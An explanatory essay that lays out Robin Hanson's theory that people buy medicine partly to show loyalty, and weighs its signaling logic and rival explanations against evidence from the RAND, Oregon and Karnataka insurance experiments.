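# Robin Hanson's theory that medical spending signals caring

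## What does Hanson claim, and how could medicine show that you care?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that people give medical care partly to show loyalty and concern, and accept it partly to be shown the same. Paying for a parent's operation may help the parent recover. It also lets the parent, and anyone watching, see whom the parent can count on. Hanson thinks this social use of medicine has shaped how much of it people buy, and that rich countries buy a good deal more than benefits their health. He and the writer Kevin Simler later called using medicine this way "conspicuous caring".

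### Two claims that can come apart

Hanson claims that the medicine people in rich countries get beyond some smaller amount they could have had does little, on average, for their health. His explanation for why they buy so much is that care shows loyalty.

The claim that extra medicine does little for health and the claim that people buy it to show they care could each be true without the other. Extra medicine might do little because insurance hides its price from patients, or because doctors earn more by doing more. People might also buy care to prove their devotion even if it worked very well. Hanson's Cato Unbound essay *Cut Medicine in Half* (2007) argues almost entirely for the empirical claim, and brings in loyalty only near the end, to explain how so many people could be so wrong about medicine. His main theoretical paper, *Showing that you care* (2008), instead treats the small health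 value of extra spending as one of nine puzzles for the theory to solve. Proof that extra medicine works well would therefore remove one of the theory's nine supports, while proof that it fails would support the theory no more than any other account of medical waste.

The explanatory claim depends on the idea of a signal, an action that shows others something they cannot see directly. Others can believe the signal because the action would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality it is meant to show. Suppose the seller of a used car promises to cover all repairs for two years. The owner of a sound car can make this promise because he expects small bills, while the owner of a bad car expects large ones and does not make it. A buyer who knows nothing about engines can therefore infer from the promise that the car is probably sound. The economist Michael Spence set out this kind of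 analysis in a 1974 book, and Hanson builds on it.

The empirical claim is about marginal medicine, which is the care people get when medicine is cheaper or more plentiful and go without when it is not. For example, someone with a sore knee might have a scan if it were free but wait a month if it cost $400, so that scan is marginal. Setting a broken leg is not marginal, since almost anyone would pay for it. In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* (2024), Hanson points out that what counts as marginal in practice depends on the kind of study. Researchers who compare regions look at treatments that high-spending regions provide and low-spending ones do not; those who compare hospitals look at what large hospitals do and small ones leave out; those who vary the price look at what patients choose only when it is low. These need not be the same treatments, so a finding about an extra day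 in intensive care may not apply to a scan for a sore knee.

Hanson's claim is about marginal medicine, but readers often take it to be about all medicine. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2024 that Hanson more or less believes medicine does not work. Hanson replied in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness* (2024) that he had never said so. He quoted his book with Simler, in which they compare $7,000 of medicine a year with $5,000 and call vaccines and emergency care effective. He added that if he had thought medicine useless at every level of spending, he would have proposed cutting all of it. Alexander accepted the clarified position and apologised in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care* (2024), but still disputed how Hanson reads the insurance experiments.

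To measure the value of marginal medicine, Hanson relies on aggregate studies, which measure how a broad change in medical use affects the health of a whole population. For example, researchers might compare the health of all residents in two similar towns a few years after one town made doctor visits free. A trial of a single blood-pressure pill can show that the pill works, usually under good conditions and in the patients most likely to benefit, but it leaves out the other effects of more medical care, including errors and needless procedures. An aggregate study measures the combined effect of the benefits and harms, but it cannot show which treatments helped or hurt, and a large benefit to a few patients can disappear in the average. The aggregate study Hanson relies on most is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment of the 1970s, which randomly varied the price American families paid for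 care.

### A decade of rejections

Hanson wrote *Showing That You Care* in about 1998 and was circulating a revised working paper by November 2000, but journals kept rejecting it. He later printed some of the referees' remarks in a post of the same title on his blog, Overcoming Bias. One called it "bizarre theory"; another thought health behaviour too complex for two or three factors to explain. Hanson thought there was no academic market for grand theories by people who are not stars. Meanwhile, he published a version of the argument in the 2002 essay *Why Health Is Not Special*, which uses it to cast doubt on common moral intuitions about health care. The paper appeared in 2008 in *Medical Hypotheses*, a journal that at the time printed speculative work without ordinary peer review. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), called it one of Hanson's "greatest unpublishable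 papers" and praised the journal's editor, Bruce Charlton, for taking it. Most people who know the idea met it on the blog or in *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson's 2018 book with Simler.

### Allies and illness in ancestral life

The theory starts from a picture of how human ancestors lived. In *Showing that you care* Hanson makes seven assumptions about that life:

1. Having more allies brought a person higher status.
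2. People honestly cared about their allies, so long as they remained allies.
3. Nobody could be sure which allies would remain.
4. Everyone wanted to look like an ally who would.
5. People judged this partly by watching who helped whom through illness and injury.
6. Those with few allies ran into more crises of other kinds, such as beatings, which drew effort away from looking after their health.
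7. People put more into winning allies in good times, so as to lean on them in bad ones.

The second assumption is that helpers really care about their allies, so the theory doesn't imply that they are hypocrites. But a helper who cares also wants the ally to believe it, and under the third assumption, the ally has a reason to doubt it.

Hanson cites field research on the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, who fall ill or get hurt about once a month, typically for four days and sometimes for months. Relatives and associates bring them food. Those who give more tend to receive more when they are sick or hurt themselves, and someone who gives nothing looks disloyal. This is good evidence that people can see care for the sick as a sign of loyalty, but weaker evidence that such care was special, because the Ache treat it much as they treat sharing meat, helping to build a hut or joining in revenge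 for a friend's killing.

Any argument of this type is open to the objection that a clever author can invent an ancestral story to fit whatever people do now. Hanson acknowledges this, and he guards against it by explaining many puzzles with a few assumptions that are plausible in their own right. By that standard the result is respectable but not outstanding, because he uses seven assumptions to explain nine puzzles and knew the puzzles before he chose the assumptions. Hanson himself writes in the paper's abstract that the assumptions account for the puzzles "moderately well".

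### Why rare, costly help is believable

Human ancestors could show loyalty by grooming each other, gossiping, sharing food, throwing feasts, nursing the sick and fighting beside their friends. Hanson argues that some of these acts are stronger evidence of loyalty than others. Grooming takes little effort and happens often, so it shows only short-term attachment. Someone who plans to betray a companion can keep grooming them until the day before. A yearly feast takes enough resources that the host has to consider whether the guests will still be allies for most of the coming year. Care during a serious illness is stronger evidence still, because it demands a lot from the person giving it and comes when the other person most needs it.

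This example of how the sorting works uses invented numbers, not Hanson's. Suppose a helper who is thought loyal will receive 10 units of future help if the alliance lasts the year. A committed helper puts the chance of that at 0.9, which makes the reward worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units, while a wavering helper puts it at 0.3, which makes the reward worth 3. If nursing a sick ally takes time and effort worth 2 units, both will do it and the ally learns nothing about their loyalty. If it takes 10, neither will. Anywhere between 3 and 9, only the committed helper gains by helping, so the ally can tell them apart.

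This calculation doesn't depend on whether the care heals. A useless poultice that costs 5 units separates the two helpers as well as a cure that costs 5. A helper who cares would still prefer the cure, but that preference earns no extra credit for loyalty. The size of the reward does matter. If being thought loyal earns 20 units instead of 10, then with the same chances as before, it is worth 18 to the committed helper and 6 to the wavering one. Spending 5 no longer separates them, because the wavering helper would now spend it too. The minimum spending needed to separate them has doubled from 3 to 6, although no one is sicker than before.

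The same numbers show why grooming fails. If the risk of a break is spread evenly over the year, a wavering helper with a 0.3 chance of lasting the year still has about a 99.7 per cent chance of lasting until tomorrow, compared with about 99.97 per cent for the committed helper. A favour that the other person returns tomorrow is therefore worth almost the same to both, so in practice no level of sacrifice would deter the wavering helper without also deterring the committed one.

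The Ache fit this argument only in part. An illness every month is not rare, and four days of food is not a great sacrifice, so the argument has to depend on the episodes that last for months.

### Why the habit would survive today

Hanson argues by analogy with courtship that modern people have not found better proofs of loyalty, though in principle they could. People who want to show a possible partner that they are healthy, rich and clever still rely on physique, expensive possessions and witty talk, although a medical test, a bank statement and an exam score would be cheaper and more reliable. Hanson infers that the mind judges these qualities by old, specific and largely unconscious routines, and supposes that it judges loyalty the same way. In his account, a patient warms to someone who pays for their doctor much as a sick forager warmed to whoever brought food. Neither the patient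 nor the payer needs to think about signals, and both can sincerely believe that the whole purpose is to get the patient well.

The analogy may also explain why people rely so much on medicine to show that they care. War and revenge were once comparable ways to prove loyalty, but states have taken over both. Caring for the sick is one of the few strong, ancient signals that families and friends can still send.

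Insurance is a problem for this argument because it turns a rare, heavy expense into a small, regular premium. Paying for care then resembles grooming more than nursing someone through a long illness. Hanson concedes that, for this reason, health care "can no longer credibly signal long-term loyalty". He suggests that old habits may lead people to pay premiums only for those they expect to keep as allies, or that payers may not discriminate in this way and the people who receive the care are fooled. The theory can therefore treat medicine as a true signal in Spence's sense under ancestral conditions, but for insured people today Hanson has to make the looser claim that they still behave as though it were one.

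### What the theory predicts

The first prediction, which follows directly from the arithmetic, is that how much a helper spends should matter more than how well the care works. Hanson compares medicine to a box of chocolates. The giver buys a box big enough to stand out from what a less devoted person would bring, without estimating how hungry the recipient is. If people buy medicine in the same way, they will keep adding care after it has stopped doing much good, and marginal medicine will have little effect on health, which is Hanson's empirical claim.

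The theory also implies that well-known marks of quality should count for more than private information. A daughter might learn from obscure statistics that an unknown local surgeon loses fewer patients than a famous hospital. Sending her mother to the local surgeon would be the better medical choice, but her mother and the rest of the family know only the hospital's name, so choosing the hospital would look more caring to them. Information that only one side has can't earn the giver credit for caring, so neither giver nor recipient has much reason to look for it.

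Hanson's theory also predicts that groups will want to pay for their members' care. A family, employer or nation that looks after its sick gives them reason to believe it will stand by them, and it can expect loyalty in return. On this view, voters support national health insurance largely to express solidarity, and would support it even if private insurance markets worked well. One of the referees' comments was that a taxpayer "will not generally place much weight" on the care of one anonymous stranger. A separate comment was that employers have a simpler motive, which is to have reliable workers. Hanson can answer the first comment only by assuming that people feel about a nation of millions roughly as their ancestors felt about their band. The second is a rival explanation that doesn't involve signaling.

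Hanson's last main prediction is that people will want to regulate the health habits of those with low status. Someone with few allies faces more crises, so he may sensibly put money and effort into getting through the month instead of into his long-term health. A friend cares about him only in the futures where they are still friends, while he cares about himself in all of them. In the futures where the friendship lasts, he is also more likely to have other allies, and so to suffer fewer crises and benefit more from having stayed healthy. The friend therefore wants him to invest more in his health than he would choose to. This gap is widest for people of low status, whose alliances are the least secure. Hanson thinks it leads to paternalism, in the form of lectures and bans that people explain to themselves as a remedy for ignorance. One referee replied that in many countries the poor get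 no care at all, which is hard to reconcile with a general urge to press it on them.

In *Showing that you care*, Hanson also uses his theory to predict that demand for shared medical care and for regulation of health habits will stay strong, and that medical spending will keep taking a growing share of income, whatever their effects on health.

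## Is showing care the best explanation of how people use medicine?

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and Simler look for a motive that would explain why people in rich countries consume more medicine than they need to stay healthy. One of their examples is the last illness of Charles II of England, in February 1685. Wiblin and Harris list some of his treatments in *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), an interview with Hanson for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The royal doctors made the king swallow a toxic metal, blistered his scalp, attached pigeon droppings to his feet and gave him forty drops of fluid from a human skull, all while keeping the public informed. He died within days. Hanson suspects that the doctors wanted to convince both the king and the public that they had done everything possible.

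The story is weaker evidence than it looks. The doctors may have believed in their remedies, and anyone who treats a king has reason to fear being blamed if he dies. Charles also bore most of the suffering, whereas a proof of loyalty should require a sacrifice from the person who gives it.

Hanson's everyday example fits the theory better. A child scrapes a knee, a parent kisses it, and the child calms down, although the kiss has no medical effect. Hanson and Simler think adults do something similar with doctors and hospitals. In their view, the spouse who insists on an appointment, the friend who minds the children and the employer who pays for the insurance all hope for a little loyalty in return.

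Hanson and Simler accept that medicine does more than show care. They write in their introduction that "expensive medical care does heal us", as quoted in Anagora's *the elephant in the brain*, a reader's notes on the book. Hanson told Wiblin and Harris that the official motive is like the excuse that the dog ate the homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do. To support the theory, they therefore need cases where people behave differently than they would if they only wanted to get well.

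### Patients who ignore death rates

The most striking of these cases is patients' apparent lack of interest in information about quality. Hanson describes a survey in Pennsylvania, where the state had published death rates for heart surgery by surgeon and hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Rates ranged from 1 to 5 per cent among the hospitals patients could choose. Of 474 patients, 4 said the figures had influenced their choice, and only 8 per cent said they would pay $50 to see them.

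Moving from the worst of those hospitals to the best would save 4 patients in every 100. Someone who trusted the figures, could act on them and still refused to pay $50 for that improvement would be valuing his life at less than $1,250. Hanson's explanation is that people get no credit for caring by using obscure statistics. But this can't be the whole answer, because a patient who goes to hospital partly to feel cared for still wants to survive.

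Ignorance explains a good part of why so few patients used the ratings. The blogger Artir Kel, who reviewed the book on his site Nintil, notes that only 12 per cent of the patients had known before their operations that the ratings existed. Once they heard about them, 56 per cent were interested in seeing them. Twelve per cent of 474 is about 57 people, so the 4 who used the ratings were about 7 per cent of those who could have. That share is still low, but much less strange than 4 in 474.

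A second finding has the same ambiguity. When the US government published death rates for hospitals, a hospital with twice the adjusted mortality of another had only 0.8 per cent fewer patients. A press report of a single suspicious death reduced a hospital's patient numbers by 9 per cent. Hanson's theory predicts this, because the whole family may have seen the news story, and sending a parent to that hospital would look careless. But the same pattern would appear if many people read newspapers and few read government tables.

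### What richer people and richer nations spend

Hanson also relies on a puzzle about income. Within a country, richer people spend a smaller share of their income on medicine than poorer people do, but richer nations spend a larger share than poorer nations. If income causes these differences, doubling one person's income while everyone else's stays the same less than doubles his medical spending, but doubling the whole nation's income more than doubles its spending. Hanson's explanation is that people are keeping up with their neighbours. In his theory, a gift of medical care has to stand out from what a less devoted person would give, and that costs more where everyone is richer.

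Insurance could produce the same pattern. Members of one insurance scheme get roughly similar care whatever they earn, so the share of income spent on care falls as income rises, and serious illness also makes people poorer. A nation has no outside insurer, and a richer one can buy treatments that a poorer one can't afford. Nintil points out that national totals don't show whether a person with a given income spends more after moving among richer neighbours, which is what the theory predicts. It also cites a 2013 OECD review, which found that newer studies, including some that used oil shocks as natural experiments, suggested that medical spending doesn't rise faster than national income. I wouldn't put much weight on this finding either way.

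Women, parents and married people also visit doctors more often than others, although they tend to be healthier. Hanson argues that they need more assurance of loyalty. The visits alone can't confirm this, since a wife who pushes her healthy husband to get a check-up may simply be worried about him.

### Taxpayers, employers and the very old

Besides the referee's objection about taxpayers and anonymous patients, there is another problem with treating support for national health insurance as a signal. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that people vote in secret, so a vote for it can't show anyone anything. Hanson's best evidence on the other side is that Germany introduced national health insurance in 1883 and Japan in 1922, in both cases, he argues, partly to win over workers unhappy with industrialisation. If the government is the giver and the worker the recipient, no taxpayer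 has to care about a stranger. But this explains why leaders offer insurance better than it explains why voters want it.

The referees point out that employers want reliable workers. That would explain why employers pay for care that gets people back to work, but not why they pay for care that does nothing for workers' health, unless employers overrate marginal medicine as much as everyone else does.

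Very old people are harder for the theory to explain, because they receive a great deal of care and have little time left to return the favour. Hanson's closest reply is a passing suggestion in his 2002 essay that the elderly may have had high status among our ancestors. A commenter on Overcoming Bias proposed instead that people help the old to show onlookers that they are caring. A daughter at her dying mother's bedside, for example, shows her brother and her husband what she might one day do for them. This makes the theory vaguer, though, since many other kind acts would build the same reputation. Old people are also ill more often, which is a competing explanation for the care they receive.

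### Are the ordinary explanations too easy?

Kel, like the referee who wanted more than two or three factors, gives each behaviour its own ordinary cause. In his account, insured patients choose the most expensive treatment because someone else pays and because they take a high price as a sign of quality. People defer to doctors as they defer to lawyers and mechanics. They urge a sick friend to have surgery but don't urge a healthy friend to exercise, because they respect how the healthy friend wants to live.

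Kel also thinks the theory predicts things that don't happen. Nobody gives a blood test as a birthday present, and people talk about their holidays far more than about their medical care. The birthday example is weak, because in Hanson's theory people prove their loyalty by helping in a crisis. The second example is a stronger objection, since a patient who wants others to see that she is cared for should talk about her medical care.

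Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, that anyone can invent a separate explanation for each pattern. If people were merely ignorant about medicine, they would buy too little as often as too much. Kel therefore needs one extra assumption to explain why people err in a particular direction, and another to explain why they do so in so many times and places. Each assumption lowers the probability that the whole account is right. For example, if a hypothetical account needed five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all were true would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

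In Nintil's *Ad hoc explanations*, Kel answers that his assumptions are much more likely to be true than that, because people already accept them on other grounds. Five assumptions that are each 95 per cent likely would have a 77 per cent chance of all being true. He also offers evidence that people err towards too much medicine. In one survey, doctors estimated that about a fifth of care is unnecessary and blamed fear of lawsuits and pressure from patients. Other research found that patients and doctors both tend to overestimate the benefits of treatment and underestimate its harms.

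Pressure from patients is part of what Hanson set out to explain, so evidence of it doesn't favour either side. Hanson also objected that a general bias can't explain why people overbuy medicine in particular, since they can't overbuy everything. Kel's best response is that most illnesses get better by themselves, so patients credit whatever they took. That error is common in medicine, always makes treatment look more effective than it is, and could have misled Charles II's doctors as easily as a modern patient.

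The two men also tried to settle the matter with a bet. Kel expected waste to shrink as medical knowledge improved, and health spending to eventually fall as a share of national income. Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that the share would rise within ten years in the richest quarter of nations, and Kel proposed a forty-year bet instead. A rise or fall in the share would be weak evidence about motives, since ageing populations and new technology can also raise spending. Hanson conceded in the same exchange that he and Simler "haven't proven the centrality of the hidden motives we postulate".

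### Hidden prices, fear and Kling's infant

Hanson allows for other causes. In an email that the economist Arnold Kling published on Econlib in 2006, Hanson suggested that fear of death and the wish to show care might together lead people to trust doctors too much. He added that overconfidence and financial interests could lead doctors to reject outside judgements of their work.

The simplest rival explanation is that insurance hides prices. That explains why patients accept a scan that they would not buy for $400, but not why they ignore hospitals' death rates, since a patient who pays the same at every hospital has more reason to pick the best one. Doctors who earn more by doing more have a motive to recommend extra care, but that doesn't explain patients' lack of curiosity either. Fear might, because a frightened person may prefer trusting the surgeon to looking at the odds.

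Wiblin told Hanson that he goes to the doctor to get cured, not to feel looked after. To separate the need for care from the fear of illness, Hanson asked him to imagine hiking somewhere remote for weeks with worsening symptoms and nobody to examine them. But that hiker would fear the disease as well as feel lonely, so the example doesn't separate the two.

Kling disputes how much there is to explain. He imagines a $100,000 procedure that saves an infant's life, alongside $7 million of useless care for other people. Saving the infant could justify the whole cost, yet a comparison of high-spending and low-spending regions might not reveal the benefit. Much of the waste would also be visible only afterwards, as when a cancer test has a 3 per cent chance of extending a patient's life and otherwise does nothing.

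Hanson replied that large statistical studies would have detected Kling's rate of one life saved per $7.1 million, but that depends on how large the studies were. Suppose two otherwise identical regions each have a million people and about 8,500 deaths a year, and one spends $1,000 more per person. At Kling's rate, the extra billion dollars would save about 140 lives. Chance alone would typically make the two death counts differ by about 130, so the benefit could easily go unnoticed in one year of data but would probably show up in ten. If Kling is right, people buy a good deal of marginal medicine for the ordinary reason that it sometimes saves a life.

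### When the patient sends the signal

*Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support*, published in 2019 by de Barra, Cownden and Jansson, also models medicine as a signal, but one sent by the patient rather than by the people caring for them. The paper tries to explain why so many societies have favoured painful and useless treatments such as bloodletting when a warm bath would have done at least as much good. The model starts from the fact that sick people need food and rest, which others must provide, and that healthy people can get the same help by pretending to be ill.

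Suppose a relative gives up 1 unit to look after someone, and the care is worth 8 units to a sick person but 2 to a faker. These numbers are invented. According to the theory of kin selection, helping is worthwhile if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of the two people, exceeds what the helper gives up. An uncle and niece have a relatedness of a quarter, so helping a sick niece is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 units to the uncle, more than the 1 he gives up, but helping a niece who is faking is worth only 0.5. If he can't tell which she is and fakers are common, he may do better to help nobody.

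Now suppose the uncle helps only those who accept a treatment unpleasant enough to reduce the patient's gain by 2 units. The faker then gains nothing and stops asking. The sick niece still gains 6, and helping her is still worth 1.5 to her uncle. The harmful treatment makes care possible when fakers would otherwise have prevented it.

In Hanson's theory the helper bears the burden of treatment to prove loyalty to the patient, whereas in de Barra and colleagues' model the patient bears it to prove need to the helper. They cite a police officer with chronic back pain who thought his operations had made him worse but noticed that his family and colleagues grew more sympathetic after each one. His case fits their model better than Hanson's. Their model also predicts harsher treatment for illnesses that are easy to fake, and gentler treatment for children and the elderly, because caring for them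 means less lost work for helpers. It has trouble explaining the treatment of Charles II, whose illness was hardly in doubt, and it does not explain useless scans that cause no discomfort.

### How to test for the caring motive

None of the evidence above measures the wish to show care directly. An experiment could do so by keeping the treatment the same and changing who knows about it. For example, adult children could choose a hospital for a parent's operation, either a famous one with a 5 per cent death rate or an unknown one with a 1 per cent rate. All the children would see the rates, but only half would be told that the parent and the rest of the family would see them too. If ignorance is the problem, both groups should choose the safer hospital about equally often. If Hanson is right, the children whose relatives won't see the rates should choose the famous hospital more often than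 the others do. A similar experiment could test whether people will pay more for a relative's extra care when the relative will find out who paid.

de Barra and colleagues suggest a test of their own model that uses clinical trials in which chance decides whether a patient has an invasive treatment or a gentler one. If accepting an operation proves need, friends and family should give more help to the patients who had one, at least when the illness is hard to see.

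The placebo effect offers another possible test, because Hanson thinks a dummy pill may soothe patients by showing that someone is looking after them. Commenters on Overcoming Bias proposed giving some patients a placebo, others a hug and sympathy, and the rest nothing, but one objected that a pill and a hug may not show the same amount of care. Another asked what would happen if a sick person with nobody to look after him stole a dummy pill and believed in it. If it relieved his pain as well as a pill from a doctor, the relief would come from expectation and not from being cared for.

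## Does more medicine make people healthier?

Hanson's Cato Unbound essay starts with studies comparing places that spend heavily on medicine with places that spend less. In the largest, Fisher and colleagues studied five million patients of Medicare, the US government's insurance for the elderly, in 3,400 hospital regions. They adjusted for age, income, illness rates and many other factors. Hanson calculated from their results that spending $1,000 more per person in the last six months of life changed patients' lifespans by somewhere between a gain of 5 days and a loss of 20 days.

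Everyone in that comparison had insurance, so it is evidence about what extra care does for people who already get plenty. Even for them it is inconclusive, because regions with sicker people need more medicine, and if the adjustments miss some of the sickness, care that helps will look useless. Hanson accepts this, so he gives most weight to an experiment that assigned insurance at random.

### The RAND experiment

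In the early 1970s Americans were debating whether the government should make medical care free for everyone. To find out what free care would do, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, insured families in six parts of the country for three to five years. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) describes the main plans. One paid for everything. Others charged families 25, 50 or 95 per cent of each bill, up to a yearly limit of 5, 10 or 15 per cent of their income or $1,000, whichever was less. Some families instead joined a health maintenance organisation (HMO), whose own doctors treated them for free.

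Published counts of participants differ because they cover different groups. Brook, Keeler and colleagues count more than 7,700 people in 2,750 families. *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2012) counts 5,800 because it leaves out 1,200 people whom RAND assigned to the HMO. The other 700 or so were probably existing HMO members whom RAND followed for comparison. The main health results come from 3,958 people aged 14 to 61, of whom 1,294 had free care and 2,664 paid part of their bills.

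Families who paid 25 per cent of their bills spent 20 per cent less on medicine than families with free care, and those who paid 95 per cent spent about 30 per cent less. Families with free care therefore spent between 25 and 43 per cent more than these groups, so Hanson's figure of about 30 per cent more is a fair summary.

Brook, Ware and Rogers (1983) found that, for the average participant, this extra medicine had no significant effect on eight measures of health and health habits. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out "all but a minimal influence" in either direction, though they were less certain for some subgroups. Free care did improve eyesight, and it lowered diastolic blood pressure by an average of 0.8 mm Hg. Among people with low incomes and high blood pressure, it fell by about 3 mm Hg.

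All these families had insurance against large bills, so RAND compared good insurance with better insurance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about well-insured people of working age in the 1970s, but it can't show what happens to people with no insurance. It was also too small to measure the effect on deaths directly.

### Was the blood-pressure result luck?

Hanson accepts that free care improved eyesight, but he credits eyeglasses, which he regards as physics, not medicine. He sets aside the blood-pressure result because the researchers looked at about 30 measures, as he notes in *RAND Health Insurance Experiment* on Overcoming Bias. The result's p-value was 0.03, meaning that if free care had no effect on blood pressure, chance would produce a difference at least that large 3 per cent of the time. If the 30 tests were independent and free care affected none of the measures,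 the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent.

Some of RAND's later work supports Hanson. *Effects of Cost Sharing on Physiological Health, Health Practices, and Worry* (Keeler, Sloss and colleagues, 1987) examined 20 more physiological measures. People who paid part of their bills did better than people with free care on 12 of them, and significantly worse only on near vision. If free care improved health in many small ways, people who had it should have done better on more of the 20 measures.

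The 60 per cent figure, however, is calculated as if every measure were equally likely to improve. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that doctors in the 1970s had no good drugs for smoking or obesity and rarely prescribed the weak cholesterol drugs they had. They did have reasonable drugs for blood pressure, so it was one of the few measures that an extra visit to the doctor could be expected to improve.

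*How Free Care Reduced Hypertension in the Health Insurance Experiment* (Keeler, Brook and colleagues, 1985) found that free care mainly helped people who needed it. It lowered blood pressure by 1.9 mm Hg in people with hypertension, and by 3.5 mm Hg in the low-income people among them. The researchers attributed this to extra contact with doctors, who found and treated previously untreated cases. According to Alexander, free care made people with hypertension 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment (p < 0.001).

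The larger fall among people with hypertension isn't independent proof, because it comes from the same readings as the average. The rise in treatment is much harder to attribute to chance, since its p-value would still be below 0.03 after a strict correction for 30 tests, which multiplies it by 30. The size of the fall in blood pressure is also plausible given the rise in treatment. If 20 more patients in every 100 got treatment and the average fell by 1.9 mm Hg, newly treated patients' pressure fell by an average of about 9.5 (1.9 ÷ 0.2), close to the 10 points that Alexander considers plausible for these drugs. With the follow-up, the first result probably wasn't chance, though Hanson was right that it could have been.

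RAND's researchers estimated that if 1,000 fifty-year-old men at elevated risk had free care, about 11 more of them would be alive five years later. Hanson objects that the researchers chose their index of risk well after the experiment began. He also calculates that even if the effect were real, it would give the average patient about fifty more days of life for 30 per cent more lifetime medical spending. The researchers did not think the gain justified free care for all adults.

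Hanson is less strict with a result that supports his view. In the Cato Unbound essay, he reports that free care lowered general health index scores by 3 per cent among poor people who began in reasonable health. That result came from one subgroup and was significant only at the 7 per cent level, so it fails his own test more clearly than the blood-pressure result does.

### The people who left

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people stay in their assigned groups. The economist John Nyman noted that 5 of the 1,294 adults with free care left voluntarily, compared with 179 of the 2,664 who paid part of their bills. He suspected that many of the 179 had just learned that they needed expensive hospital treatment and had gone back to their old insurance. If so, the cost-sharing plans lost some of their sickest members, and the remaining members made these groups look healthier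 than they should have. Hanson, who reported these figures on Overcoming Bias, called this "a valid concern" and one more reason to repeat the experiment.

In *Attrition in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* (2008), Newhouse, Brook and colleagues replied that a family facing a hospital stay would have lost money by leaving the experiment. Every adult in every family that left would have needed a hospital stay each year for departures to explain the whole difference in hospital use. The researchers also obtained later health data on most of the leavers, and including these data did not change the health results. Nyman still thought the sixteenfold difference in departures was compelling evidence.

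Aron-Dine and colleagues found a bigger imbalance when they also counted people who refused to join after learning their plan. In the free plan, 88 per cent of people offered a place completed the experiment, compared with 63 per cent in the 95 per cent plan. To see how much this could matter, they removed the highest-spending 28 per cent of people from the free plan to make the completion rates equal. Free care still raised total spending on most of their measures, though perhaps by much less than the original figures suggested, and they could no longer confirm that it raised hospital spending.

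They did not re-examine the health results, partly because the publicly available health data are incomplete. RAND's defence therefore still has a weakness. Newhouse and colleagues had followed up people who left early, but most of the difference in completion rates came from people who never joined.

### Oregon and statistical power

In 2008 Oregon had room for more people in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, and drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000. This experiment comes closer than RAND to the situation of the uninsured poor. For *The Oregon Experiment*, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) interviewed and examined 12,229 people about two years after the lottery. Winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only about 24 percentage points, since many winners did not apply or did not qualify. They therefore multiplied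 the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by about four to estimate the effect of Medicaid itself.

Medicaid raised medical spending by about 35 per cent and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. It reduced the share of people who screened positive for depression from 30 to 21 per cent. It had no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol or HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The rise in antidepressant use was not significant, so relief from debt may explain as much of the improvement in depression as medicine does. Hanson also notes that most of the improvement in people's ratings of their own health came before they had received any treatment.

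Alexander argues that we can learn little from the physical results because the study had low statistical power, meaning it had little chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. Diabetes is his clearest example. Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes drugs by about 5 percentage points, from 6.4 per cent, and these drugs lower HbA1c by about one percentage point. If they worked as expected, average HbA1c would fall by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points. The study's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with its data, ran about 0.1 points either side of zero, so it included both the expected benefit and no benefit.

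With an interval that wide, the study had only about a one in six chance of detecting a fall of 0.05. To raise the chance to 80 per cent, the researchers would have needed roughly eight times as many people, or about 100,000. They acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, that their intervals were wide enough to include clinically significant improvements.

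The blood-pressure result shows why Oregon's lack of statistically significant effects doesn't make it a second failure after RAND. Baicker and colleagues estimated that Medicaid lowered diastolic pressure by 0.81 mm Hg, almost exactly RAND's 0.8. But their confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.65 to a rise of 1.04, so they could neither confirm nor refute RAND's result.

Later researchers have looked for groups that benefited more than average. According to UCLA Health, a reanalysis in *The BMJ* found that Medicaid lowered blood pressure for some people. In *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Hattab, Doherty and colleagues (2024) looked at other outcomes, including self-reported health. They found only weak evidence that the effects differed between groups, and warned that the study was too small to examine subgroups reliably.

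### Karnataka: did insurance lead to more care?

A much larger trial in the Indian state of Karnataka covered about 52,300 people. Researchers offered some of them free or cheaper hospital insurance and followed everyone for three and a half years. They tracked 82 outcomes, and only 3 of several hundred estimates remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing. Hanson considers this further evidence that more medicine doesn't improve health.

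Alexander answers that insurance can improve health only if it brings people to a doctor, the doctor diagnoses them, the diagnosis leads to treatment, and the treatment works. He argues that in Karnataka the insurance failed at the first step. Many people did not know how to use their insurance cards, and more than half of those who tried reported that the doctor refused them. People with the insurance were not significantly more likely to have surgery or give birth in a hospital.

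In his reply to Alexander, Hanson cites the trial's figures on insurance use. After 18 months, 13.46 per cent of the free-insurance group were using insurance in a given year, compared with 7.72 per cent of the control group. After three and a half years, the figures were 2.56 and 0.64 per cent. Alexander responded in *Response to Hanson On Health Care* (2024) that Hanson had left out the next part of the passage. That part reported that the increase depended on spillovers, in which one person's insurance encouraged others in the same village to use theirs, and that the direct effect of being offered insurance was not significant.

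Hanson is right that use rose, but at 18 months the difference was only about 6 people in 100. The researchers could rule out average health gains larger than about 0.11 standard deviations, which Hanson regards as a meaningful limit. But if only 6 people in 100 got extra care, each would have had to gain almost 2 standard deviations to raise the average that much (0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8). Even if three times as many got extra care over the whole trial, each would have had to gain about 0.6 standard deviations, which is more than many useful treatments achieve. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the value of hospital care for either poor or well-insured people.

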